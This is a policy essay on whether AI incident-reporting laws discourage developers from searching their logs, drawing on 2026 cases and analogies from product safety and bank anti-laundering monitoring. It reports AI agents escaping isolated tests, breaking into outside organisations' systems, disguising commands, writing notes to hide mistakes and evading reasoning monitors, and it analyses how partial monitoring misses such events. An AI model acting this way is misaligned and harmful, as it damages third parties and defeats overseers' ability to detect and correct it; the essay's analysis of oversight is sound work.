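Suppose a frontier developer tests an unreleased model overnight. The model should have no internet access, but in the morning an engineer notices a log entry showing a connection to an outside server. The engineer assumes somebody set up the test wrongly and moves on. In fact, the model had switched off a monitor, falsified the record of its actions and broken into another company's computers. A proper investigation would have shown that this was a critical safety incident.

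California gives the company 15 days from "discovering" the incident to report it. The reporting section doesn't specify whether a company discovers an incident when it first holds the evidence or only when it understands what happened. The second reading seems more natural, and it would mean that this company has found an odd log entry but has not yet discovered the incident.

In New York, the duty to report can begin when a developer makes a "determination" that an incident has occurred, or when it learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. Illinois uses only the second trigger. A company could avoid making a determination, but the second trigger applies even if the company never reaches a conclusion. One unexplained connection probably wouldn't support a reasonable belief that the model had deceived its developer, let alone that catastrophic risk had increased.

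If the engineer also reads the entries about the monitor and the false record, the 72 hours have arguably begun in New York and Illinois, even if nobody at the company calls the events an "incident". In California, the company could still argue that it hadn't discovered one. The "reasonable belief" wording therefore deals with a company that has the facts but won't draw the obvious conclusion. It does much less about a company whose staff never read the other entries, because somebody has to learn the facts first. It is also unclear whether a company has "learned" something that its log-scanning software flagged but no employee opened.

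Hennis (2026) explains in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep track of, document and report serious incidents. Keeping track suggests a continuing effort, so a company that routinely ignored odd log entries might break the rule before it knew of any incident. But the Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so a break-in that did little damage might not qualify.

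Article 73 wouldn't cover the overnight test, because the model isn't a high-risk system on the market. If the odd entry came from a hiring system already on sale, the provider would have to report once it had established that the system had probably caused a serious incident, or once it suspected this if someone had died. Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate, but only after it has reported, so that duty doesn't help with an entry that nobody followed up. In some cases the 15-day reporting deadline runs from when a customer using the system becomes aware of the incident, so the provider's own ignorance doesn't always delay it.

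### Whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, considered whether the state laws required a report. Only California's was in force at the time, but all three would give the same answer because they share a definition. The breach caused no death, injury or mass damage, so OpenAI had to report it only if it met every part of the definition's clause on deception:

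- Deception against the developer. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. On the other hand, they may simply have used every means available, and the public reports didn't show whether they had tried to hide it.
- Outside a test designed to provoke it. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, but as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI hadn't designed it to provoke an attack on a real company. They thought this condition was arguably met.
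- Materially increased catastrophic risk. This is the hardest to satisfy. The breach did limited financial harm, and most improvements in a model's abilities raise the possible damage to some extent.

Arnold and Llerena concluded that the law arguably didn't require a report. They wrote in July, before the independent evaluator METR published its investigation, so the evidence on deception may look different now. The condition about catastrophic risk remains the main obstacle to a duty to report.

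That condition also gives a developer a reason not to analyse what happened. A developer can hardly hold a reasonable belief about whether an event shows materially increased catastrophic risk without doing the work to find out. Arnold and Llerena object that a report is supposed to produce this kind of information, so it makes little sense to require it before a report is due.

The exception for tests designed to provoke deception lets a developer run them without creating anything it must report, but it doesn't cover deception the developer comes across in ordinary records. If these laws discourage any kind of investigation, they are more likely to discourage reading old logs than running new tests.

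OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the breach reportable under EU law but warn that future incidents may not be. OpenAI also sent the European Commission a serious incident report about a separate event, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Hennis doubts that this event met the legal threshold, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed, so OpenAI may have reported more than it had to. But OpenAI had just said publicly that its disclosure practices needed to expand, and Hennis notes that a narrow reading of the threshold would have fit poorly with that statement.

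### What developers have to assess

Large developers in all three states must send a state agency "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from their internal use of their own models, normally every three months. Taken alone, this duty is one a developer can avoid by making no assessment, because it then has nothing to summarise.

Other provisions make it harder for a developer to stay ignorant of incidents. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law) requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including testing for dangerous capabilities, assessing the risks of internal use and identifying critical safety incidents. A company that promised to assess its internal models every quarter and then didn't would break the law. The New York State Senate's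 *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026) has nearly the same list but requires a description "in detail". Illinois will require a framework from January 1, 2028, a year after its reporting duty begins.

None of the three laws sets a minimum for the assessments, such as which tests to run or how many logs to read, so each developer largely writes the rules it must follow. A developer worried about what a review of its logs might reveal has a reason not to promise one, and it can honestly publish a framework that commits it to very little. Publication does put some pressure on developers to commit to more, because customers and journalists can compare their frameworks.

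From 2028, Illinois will also require an independent audit each year. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs and must report on the company's internal controls and whether the company followed its framework. The law doesn't require auditors to search for incidents, though a good auditor might notice that nobody follows up alerts.

The penalties are small relative to a large developer's revenue. In Illinois, a large developer that fails to report an incident or to follow its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. In the worked example's terms, Fc is low, and Fu is zero unless the company's framework committed it to looking for incidents. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the Act's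 penalty for failing to report applies only to large ones.

The EU requires more. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate the models and assess and reduce the risks, even when there are no signs of a problem. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. For high-risk systems, Article 72 requires a monitoring system based on a written plan, and the Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on what the plan should contain.

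### What the EU's code of practice adds

The details of Article 55 are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. OpenAI signed in 2025. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way.

Measure 3.5 of the Code covers post-market monitoring, which means gathering information about a model after its release. It lists methods such as collecting users' feedback, paying people who find faults, and watching public forums and software repositories for patterns of use. Measure 9.1, on identifying serious incidents, refers signatories to those methods and also has them review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They should also make reporting easier for customers and others by telling them where to report incidents.

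In the case of the company with the odd log entry, these measures help if the break-in becomes public. A signatory should notice a news story about a mysterious attack and might then check its own records. But the methods in Measure 3.5 are examples companies can choose among, and the outside sources in Measure 9.1 won't reveal an attack that the victim hasn't noticed. Post-market monitoring also covers models that are on sale, whereas the model in the example was unreleased, as was one of the two models behind the Hugging Face breach.

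Once a signatory becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident, the Code gives it two days to make a first report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Like the state laws, these limits depend on what the company knows.

The Code also refers to near misses, which Hennis points out are missing from the Act. If near misses suggest that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, the signatory has to reassess its entire safety framework. It wouldn't have to report the odd log entry as a near miss, but following it up could create a lot of work.

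An authority can also ask companies about their incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected. A company has to count its incidents to answer, which may prompt it to look for them. But a company that has searched very little can honestly give a low number, so the Commission would also need to know how each company had searched.

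### Whether disclosure duties discourage testing

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) raises the concern that disclosure duties may deter developers from testing rigorously. Polinsky and Shavell described the same problem for manufacturers.

Arnold and Llerena accept that a company has a reason to skip its risk assessment, or do it badly, if it has to report only what the assessment finds and the law sets no minimum for it. They would set a minimum that companies must meet, so that the duty to disclose the results no longer affects whether they look for problems. They would also let companies combine and anonymise their reports, so that a company doesn't suffer for having found a problem.

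Setting a minimum for risk assessments works well for planned tests of a new model, provided that regulators can specify a test worth running. Polinsky and Shavell doubted that regulators could do this for ordinary products, and AI models change much faster. A minimum is less helpful for an unusual log entry, because incidents happen when nobody planned to study them. It would therefore have to cover the records of past tests as well.

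Arnold and Llerena also want a much wider definition of a reportable incident, one that includes unexpected behaviour and security failures that have harmed nobody. This definition would have covered the Hugging Face breach, but it would also require developers to report more of the problems they might find, which gives them another reason not to look. The present laws may do little to discourage testing because so few findings would qualify. The report itself is also a small burden, since it consists of the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies, and is exempt from public records requests. Developers have more to fear from what could follow a report, such as lawsuits or pressure to delay a product.

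There is no good evidence yet on whether these laws have reduced testing. California's has applied for less than a year, and the other two haven't taken effect. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how much developers tested before and after.

Developers have their own reasons to test their models. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) acknowledges that the major companies had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. A model that deletes a customer's files or leaks the customer's secrets is bad for business, so developers benefit from finding such faults before release. Good results also help sell a model to cautious customers, as in Polinsky and Shavell's account. An agent that escapes from a test may also damage the developer's own computers.

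Liability is a more doubtful incentive, because test results can also help people who sue, as Wagner argued about chemical makers.

Most of these reasons apply to tests before a release. Customers are unlikely to know whether a developer has searched last year's logs, and the developer may have replaced the model since then. Searching old records therefore probably brings little commercial benefit, but the developer would still have to report anything serious it found.

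### Notification between states

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel gives each government a quick way to warn the other. Neither seems to have published a text that requires these warnings, defines an incident or sets a time limit. As far as is publicly known, the channel creates no duty to report and doesn't require either government to monitor its laboratories.

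The EU has something closer to a duty between governments. Article 73 of the AI Act requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. But they can report only the incidents they know about, and they will learn of few until the high-risk rules apply. The Act also allows the EU to share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements, as Arnold and Llerena note, but does not require it to. Uuk reports that the EU is again pressing for a global agreement on AI, and that its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, expects more incidents like the Hugging Face breach, which often cross borders.

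Suppose a future treaty required each government to notify the others within 24 hours of any dangerous AI incident it knew about. A government that did not want to report incidents could avoid learning of them by leaving its laboratories' test records unexamined, not sending inspectors, or requiring companies to report only disasters that everyone would hear about anyway. It could even order military laboratories never to let test logs leave the building. It could then truthfully say that it had nothing to report.

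The United States could end up in a similar position without intending to. Developers send their reports to state agencies, which may pass them on to the federal government but don't have to. Federal officials could therefore tell China that they knew of no incident while an agency in California had a report of one. China could reasonably reply that a state agency is part of the United States, and international law generally supports that view. That reply wouldn't work if no agency had ever asked the developer about incidents.

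The International Health Regulations require countries to build a working surveillance system as well as to notify, and a treaty on AI could do the same. But it could rely less on independent detection than some other treaties can. In April 1986, monitors in Sweden picked up radiation from the Chernobyl reactor before the Soviet Union had announced the accident. An AI incident sends nothing across the border unless the model attacks somebody there, and even then the victim may not know who was responsible. Hugging Face detected the breach of its systems and announced it on July 16, but the public didn't learn that the agents responsible were OpenAI's until OpenAI disclosed it five days later.

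## What AI developers found when they searched their test records

OpenAI had signs of trouble more than six weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents were in training or taking tests of hacking skill, in environments meant to isolate them from one another. They discovered they could leave messages on an internal service for installing software, and later that they could reach the internet through it. OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, 2026, describes what its staff noticed and how they responded.

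| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Took no effective action |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to agents using the message board during a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the installation service | Rebuilt the service and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
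| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems led to evidence that its agents were behind the break-in | Stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and went public on July 21 |

Two groups of staff had come across the message board before July 5, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage weren't aware of it. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had fixed the problem. By July 8 agents had reached the internet again and set up a new board, and they broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13.

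OpenAI had collected and kept the data and investigated some of it, which is much more than a company that never looks would have done. The June responders also traced the alert to its source, rather than noticing an odd log entry and moving on. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response.

In its first public statement, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the July 19 alert, but Hugging Face had already detected, stopped and announced the break-in. The alert also concerned a later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face's investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server, so they might eventually have traced the attack without OpenAI's help.

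OpenAI had software that checks agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used the software on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the software after the breach, using what it had learned about this kind of behaviour.

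Developers often switch off safeguards during hacking tests because a safeguard that blocks an attack also hides what the model can do. This explains why nothing blocked the agents, but not why OpenAI wasn't monitoring their reasoning. OpenAI says it had focused its monitoring on employees' use of coding agents rather than on research.

### What METR could investigate

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that OpenAI set the dates in scope, June 26 to July 13. Nearly all the transcripts the investigators read were from July 7 or later. The agents' behaviour in training and OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why the warnings in May and June had no effect.

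The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts for the third visit, but METR says a small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

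A footnote describes another pressure on the investigators. METR knew that its report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders to examine serious incidents, and this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, but investigators who depend on a company's invitation have some reason to be gentle, and the company has some reason not to invite anyone.

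METR has since argued for wider access. It wants investigators to be able to interview staff and search training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Anthropic searches 141,006 test runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the search began on July 23 and had identified three incidents by the next day. The company reviewed 141,006 runs of its hacking tests in which its model, Claude, could have had internet access. Across six of those runs, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

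Irregular, an outside firm, had built the tests. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, and neither company had noticed the open connection in the three months since. Anthropic reached two of the three victims before it published, and neither had noticed the break-in.

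Once Anthropic decided to search, it took about a day to find incidents that had gone unnoticed for months, so effort can't be the main reason it hadn't searched earlier. Perhaps nobody thought to check for an open connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company's monitoring had "missed" evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests as they ran but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

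The first search was also incomplete. To work quickly, Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, but this left out a batch of runs that also had internet access. Staff found the batch in August while assembling records for METR, an outside group that had agreed to investigate. It contained a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, that took place in January, three months before the earliest incident previously known.

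Haste also affected Anthropic's interpretation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, largely because Claude had repeatedly said that it was in a simulation. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that its own July claim had been too strong.

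### The search of 481 million transcripts

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. They included all those from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as training runs and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. Nobody could read that many, so the company worked in two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, the numbers that identify computers on the internet. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 per cent.
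2. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts for signs of an incident.

The first stage could miss a run in which the model used a tool that left no address in the transcript, or harm inside Anthropic's own network. *Deviant Machines* describes an agent that deleted other jobs, probably by accident, while working for an Anthropic employee, and such an incident needn't involve the internet.

The second stage depended on Claude's judgement of what other copies of Claude had done. Anthropic separately tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, and found that they would have missed the most serious of the four incidents, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The monitor concluded from the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. The second stage did recognise this incident, though it could still have missed others.

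The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is encouraging but isn't a demanding test. A search that catches 70 per cent of incidents would still find all four 24 per cent of the time (0.7⁴). Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it designed the search. It doesn't say how many milder cases the search found.

A transcript can also be misleading. METR found that OpenAI's agents successfully disguised some of their commands in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its own monitors read.

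### Monitoring a fifth of the runs

Monitoring often covers only part of the record. According to *Deviant Machines*, OpenAI's monitors covered 20 per cent of samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases. In one case, copies of a model wrote notes telling themselves to conceal mistakes, and a monitor caught this six weeks later.

If a monitor reads a random fifth of runs and always recognises misbehaviour, the chance that it catches at least one of k bad runs is

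1 − 0.8ᵏ

Reviewing a random fifth of the transcripts gives a 20 per cent chance of finding a problem that occurred in one run, 67 per cent if it occurred in five and 99 per cent if it occurred in twenty. Partial monitoring is therefore good at finding repeated behaviour but poor at finding isolated incidents. Three of Anthropic's four incidents happened in one run each, and the chance that a random fifth of the transcripts would have included all three is less than 1 per cent.

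Reading every transcript closely would be extremely expensive. METR used about $400,000 of free AI credits from OpenAI to analyse some 1,300 transcripts and run experiments. At that rate, roughly $300 per transcript, analysing 481 million would cost nearly $150 billion. An ordinary scan costs far less, because METR's transcripts were unusually long and it studied them in depth, but a developer still has to choose what to read and how carefully.

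### What others have disclosed

In July Anthropic encouraged other developers to conduct similar reviews. OpenAI has begun a much larger search. *Deviant Machines* reports that the company is going through petabytes of agents' activity logs, expects this to take months, and has been notifying dozens of third parties. OpenAI has also published reports on individual cases of misbehaviour, while cautioning that they don't indicate how often it happens.

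*Deviant Machines* collected 18 incidents that became public between February and September 2026. Most came from training, testing or internal use at OpenAI and Anthropic, and none from another developer's own records. The study left out incidents known only from press reports, so it may have missed some disclosures. A developer's absence from the list is weak evidence that its agents behaved well, because a developer that hasn't read its old logs will have little to disclose, like Apple with its few reports of child abuse images.

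The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published an incident report on August 4. It had deliberately given agents internet access in 122 runs of a hacking test. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that nobody had approved, including creating fake identities to persuade a software project's maintainer to accept malicious code. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in 35 runs.

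The institute stated how many runs it had conducted, so readers can calculate a rate of about 8 per cent. That rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's one in 23,500, because every agent in the British test had internet access, whereas Anthropic counted any run in which Claude might have had it.

Outsiders have found some incidents without seeing any company's records. Transluce, an independent laboratory, searched the public archive of a website-scanning service and found that agents doing ordinary research had tried to attack public data providers three times in May and June after normal requests failed. None of the attempts succeeded. Transluce linked two to OpenAI's agents and traced similar behaviour back to March, two months before the first message-board post.

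In September, a group led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on the German wiki the agents had taken over, after reconstructing deleted pages from the site's edit history. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

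Both discoveries were possible because the agents had left traces on public websites. The break-ins that Anthropic found had left traces in private systems, where the victims overlooked them. The developer's own logs may be the only practical way to discover such incidents.

### What a written record can cost

A company that investigates an incident also creates evidence that others can use against it. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. OpenAI's technical report dates its first warning to late May and records the June decision to let the test continue. Both details would be very useful to someone trying to prove that the attack was foreseeable.

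If the June responders had dismissed the alert without investigating it, OpenAI would have had less to explain. Another company's lawyers might conclude, like the cybersecurity lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed, that staff should write down as little as possible. Anthropic's search carried a different legal risk because it led the company to tell organisations about break-ins that at least two of them hadn't noticed, and any of them could now sue.

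OpenAI's experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, worked for its outside lawyers. Companies often use this arrangement after a cyberattack because it can let them keep the experts' work out of court. OpenAI hasn't said whether that was its reason, and it published a detailed account anyway.

Having no records can also hurt a company in court, as Merrell Dow's lack of tests did. An AI developer that can't show what it monitored may have as much trouble persuading a judge that it was careful. The argument for avoiding records is also weaker once the victim of a break-in has announced it, because investigators will ask for the logs whether or not the developer has read them.

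### The dismissed researchers

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

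The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company can have good reasons to control confidential information, even when the recipient is a safety evaluator. But if employees now believe they could lose their jobs for talking to METR, they may tell it less, whatever OpenAI intended, and that would make independent detection less likely. Neither side has said that the dispute was about avoiding a legal duty to report.

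### Did a duty to report discourage anyone from looking?

None of these companies has published how much it monitored before and after California's reporting duty began in January 2026, so outsiders can't compare the two periods. OpenAI and Anthropic both expanded their checks after July. OpenAI now requires its reasoning monitors on all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Anthropic's second search covered about 3,400 times as many transcripts as its first.

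This shows that the duty didn't stop them from looking, but they had little to fear from it, since it probably didn't cover most of what they found. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* also doubts that European reporting rules apply to the internal model that did most of the damage. The developers also searched after a public scandal, when they could all expect questions about their own tests. Like a country already suspected of an outbreak, Anthropic had less to lose by looking than it would have in June. It may even have gained some credit, and in its July post it pointed out that it had found its incidents through a "proactive review".

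Independent detection turned up events that OpenAI hadn't disclosed. As with disease outbreaks, that doesn't show why they went undisclosed. One sign of strategic ignorance would be that developers had looked least where a discovery would have hurt them most. OpenAI and Anthropic did monitor hacking tests less thoroughly than other work, even though those tests gave models the most opportunity to do something alarming. But a company would also make that choice if it cared mainly about protecting customers, or if it assumed that a sealed test couldn't harm anybody. Anthropic says that a test containing only fictional targets can appear low-risk.

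The companies' own explanations point to haste, overwork and overconfidence. Anthropic says that by the spring of 2026 it was producing training environments, the tasks models practise on, faster than its systems could check them. Its reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings about faulty environments as false alarms. It had also relied largely on a single layer of protection for its hacking tests. OpenAI staff thought they had fixed the problem in early July. Companies rarely admit to a motive worse than carelessness, but these accounts are unflattering enough to be credible.

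No public evidence shows that an AI developer declined to look at its records because of a duty to report. The most useful evidence would be internal messages about why the reasoning monitors didn't cover hacking tests, particularly those from before and after January 2026. California's lawsuit may make some of these messages public, as an unrelated lawsuit did with the text messages at Apple.

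## Duties to monitor and investigate

Lawmakers can act without proof that a company avoided its own records on purpose. Several areas of law already have rules for people who didn't know what they should have known. Some apply only once a person or company suspects a problem, while others require them to look before anything has gone wrong.

The overnight AI test is a useful case for examining these duties. The engineer dismissed an odd log entry as a set-up mistake, and nobody read the other entries, which would have revealed a break-in.

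### Wilful blindness

The leading American case on wilful blindness, *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011), concerned a copied deep fryer. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, bought a fryer made by the French firm SEB, copied everything but its outward appearance and sold the copies to an American retailer. The fryer it bought carried no US patent markings because SEB had made it for a foreign market. Pentalpha hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the design was a copy, and he found none. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a jury could find that Pentalpha had wilfully blinded itself.

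Under the willful blindness test in the U.S. Supreme Court's summary of *Global-Tech Appliances*, a party must "subjectively believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists" and "take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact". The National Law Review's *Turning Blind Eye to Critical Facts Leads to Induced Infringement* explains that neither carelessness nor knowing of a serious risk is enough.

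Neither part fits the engineer, who thought a setup mistake more likely than a break-in and did nothing to keep the truth from coming out. If the engineer had suspected a break-in and deleted the log, both parts would fit, but a court would need evidence of what they believed. Even for a suspicious engineer, leaving the log unread might not be enough, because the Supreme Court faulted the lower court's test partly for not requiring active efforts to avoid knowing.

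The doctrine of wilful blindness doesn't cover a party that never became suspicious. A developer that decides at the outset to keep no logs has no belief about any particular incident, so it can't be wilfully blind to one.

### Imputed knowledge

Other rules judge a company by what it would have known with reasonable care, regardless of what it believed. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates most American household goods, requires companies to report dangerous products within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a company is "deemed to know what it would have known if it had exercised due care" in checking complaints and similar information. That includes anything a reasonably quick investigation would have revealed.

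A company that is unsure whether it must report can investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days, according to Risk Management Magazine's *The Importance of Timely Product Safety Reporting* (2026). It may have to report even if it can't identify the defect. If AI laws used the same rule, the developer would have about ten working days to investigate the odd log entry. After that, the law would treat the developer as knowing what the other entries showed.

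The American rule on breaches of health privacy can apply even earlier. Hospitals and insurers must tell patients when somebody has improperly obtained their records. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification to individuals* treats a breach as discovered on the first day the organisation knew of it or would have known "by exercising reasonable diligence". The organisation then has at most 60 days to notify patients, and Bricker's *HIPAA Regulations* shows that any investigation must fit within that limit.

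Since this wording doesn't require a complaint, it could cover a hospital that never checks who opens its patients' files. It could also cover an AI developer whose engineer never saw an odd entry in a log that a diligent developer would have read.

Under a "should have known" rule, a regulator or judge has to decide afterwards how much diligence was enough. Richard Pierce raised this objection to penalising untested chemicals. The rule also has no effect unless the event comes to light some other way. If a court holds in December that a company should have known of a break-in in June, the ruling comes too late to warn anyone at the time of the break-in.

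### Duties to follow up

A duty to investigate is meant to make companies find information they lack while it is still useful. Under Part 803 of the Food and Drug Administration's rules, a medical device manufacturer must report within 30 days of becoming aware of information that "reasonably suggests" a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also investigate each event and evaluate the cause. The report must include what the company could learn by contacting the hospital or testing the device. If any information is missing, the company must explain why and describe how it tried to obtain it.

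The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, gives an organisation 72 hours to report a breach after becoming "aware" of it. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 9/2022* define awareness as a "reasonable degree of certainty" that an incident has compromised personal data. They allow a short initial investigation, during which the organisation doesn't count as aware.

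On its own, that would reward an organisation for staying uncertain. Under the guidelines, the organisation must therefore investigate promptly, and regulators may treat a slow response as a failure to notify if a breach did occur.

Under either approach, the developer would have to find out why a sealed test had contacted an outside server. The engineer's guess that the set-up was wrong would be a reason to check it, and the check would probably turn up the other entries. But the developer would have had nothing to follow up if nobody had noticed the first entry.

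### Duties to monitor

Banks have a duty to monitor transactions even if they have seen no sign of trouble. American banks must report transactions of $5,000 or more that they know, suspect or have reason to suspect are illicit. They must also carry out "ongoing monitoring to identify and report suspicious transactions", according to the *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that enforces these rules.

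A similar duty for AI developers would require a person or software to read the overnight log routinely. Banks avoid most of the constitutional problem that compulsory searches raise for online services, because the Supreme Court held in 1976 that the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect customers' bank records.

Large banks do most of this monitoring with software. A bank writes rules, called scenarios, such as one that flags any account receiving more than a set amount of cash in a week. Each match produces an alert, which an analyst reviews before deciding whether to investigate further or send FinCEN a suspicious activity report. The bank chooses most of the rules, so how well the monitoring works depends heavily on those choices.

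### TD Bank

In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States and part of a Canadian group, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme. According to the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true, after about 2011 its software didn't examine domestic electronic transfers such as wages and bill payments, transfers between TD accounts, or most cheques.

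As a result, between January 1, 2018 and April 12, 2024, the bank left 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion unmonitored, which was 92 per cent of all transactions and 74 per cent of their total value. On these figures, the average unmonitored transaction was about $1,250 and the average monitored one about $5,000. The bank never systematically reviewed whether its exclusions made sense, although concentrating on larger payments can be sensible. Between 2014 and late 2022, it added no new rules and removed at least nine.

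Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank. Da Ying Sze, known to staff as David, ran the largest. He sometimes deposited more than $1 million in cash in a day, and he gave employees over $57,000 in gift cards. One branch manager emailed another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL."

The executive in charge of compliance received regular reports in 2020 that showed that the network's activity was a clear outlier. She was the only recipient, but she later said she hadn't read them carefully because she assumed other executives were getting them too.

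The penalties came to about $3.1 billion (Fortune, 2024), more than the bank's 2023 net income of about $2.3 billion. The Justice Department imposed $1.89 billion, FinCEN $1.3 billion, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, $450 million. These add up to more than the total because the agencies credited some payments against one another. The bank also agreed to limit its American banks' assets to $434 billion, according to Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024).

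### Saving money or avoiding reports?

Saving money was clearly a major motive. TD expected each department to keep its budget the same from year to year, a policy it called the "flat cost paradigm". It spent less on its American anti-laundering work in 2021 than in 2018, although profits rose by about 26 per cent. In August 2019, executives listed monitoring projects they could postpone as "opportunities to reduce expenses".

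The bank admitted that the few changes it made to its rules were almost all intended to reduce alerts and the cost of reviewing them. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) adds examples, though TD neither admitted nor denied the findings that went beyond its guilty plea. Staff estimated that adding every high-risk country to the rules on cash machines would raise monthly alerts by more than 250 per cent. In 2020 the bank dropped a plan to apply some terrorist-financing rules to Zelle, a payment app, because it would have produced too many alerts.

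Banks have a duty to review alerts, so choosing rules to avoid alerts is a form of strategic ignorance. But there is little evidence that TD feared filing suspicious activity reports. The reports are confidential, and federal law protects banks from being sued for filing them. A report could eventually lead to the bank losing a customer, and FinCEN quotes sales staff who said that one group's cash made the relationship "so lucrative". That is some evidence that TD wanted to keep customers, but the evidence that budgets were a motive is much stronger.

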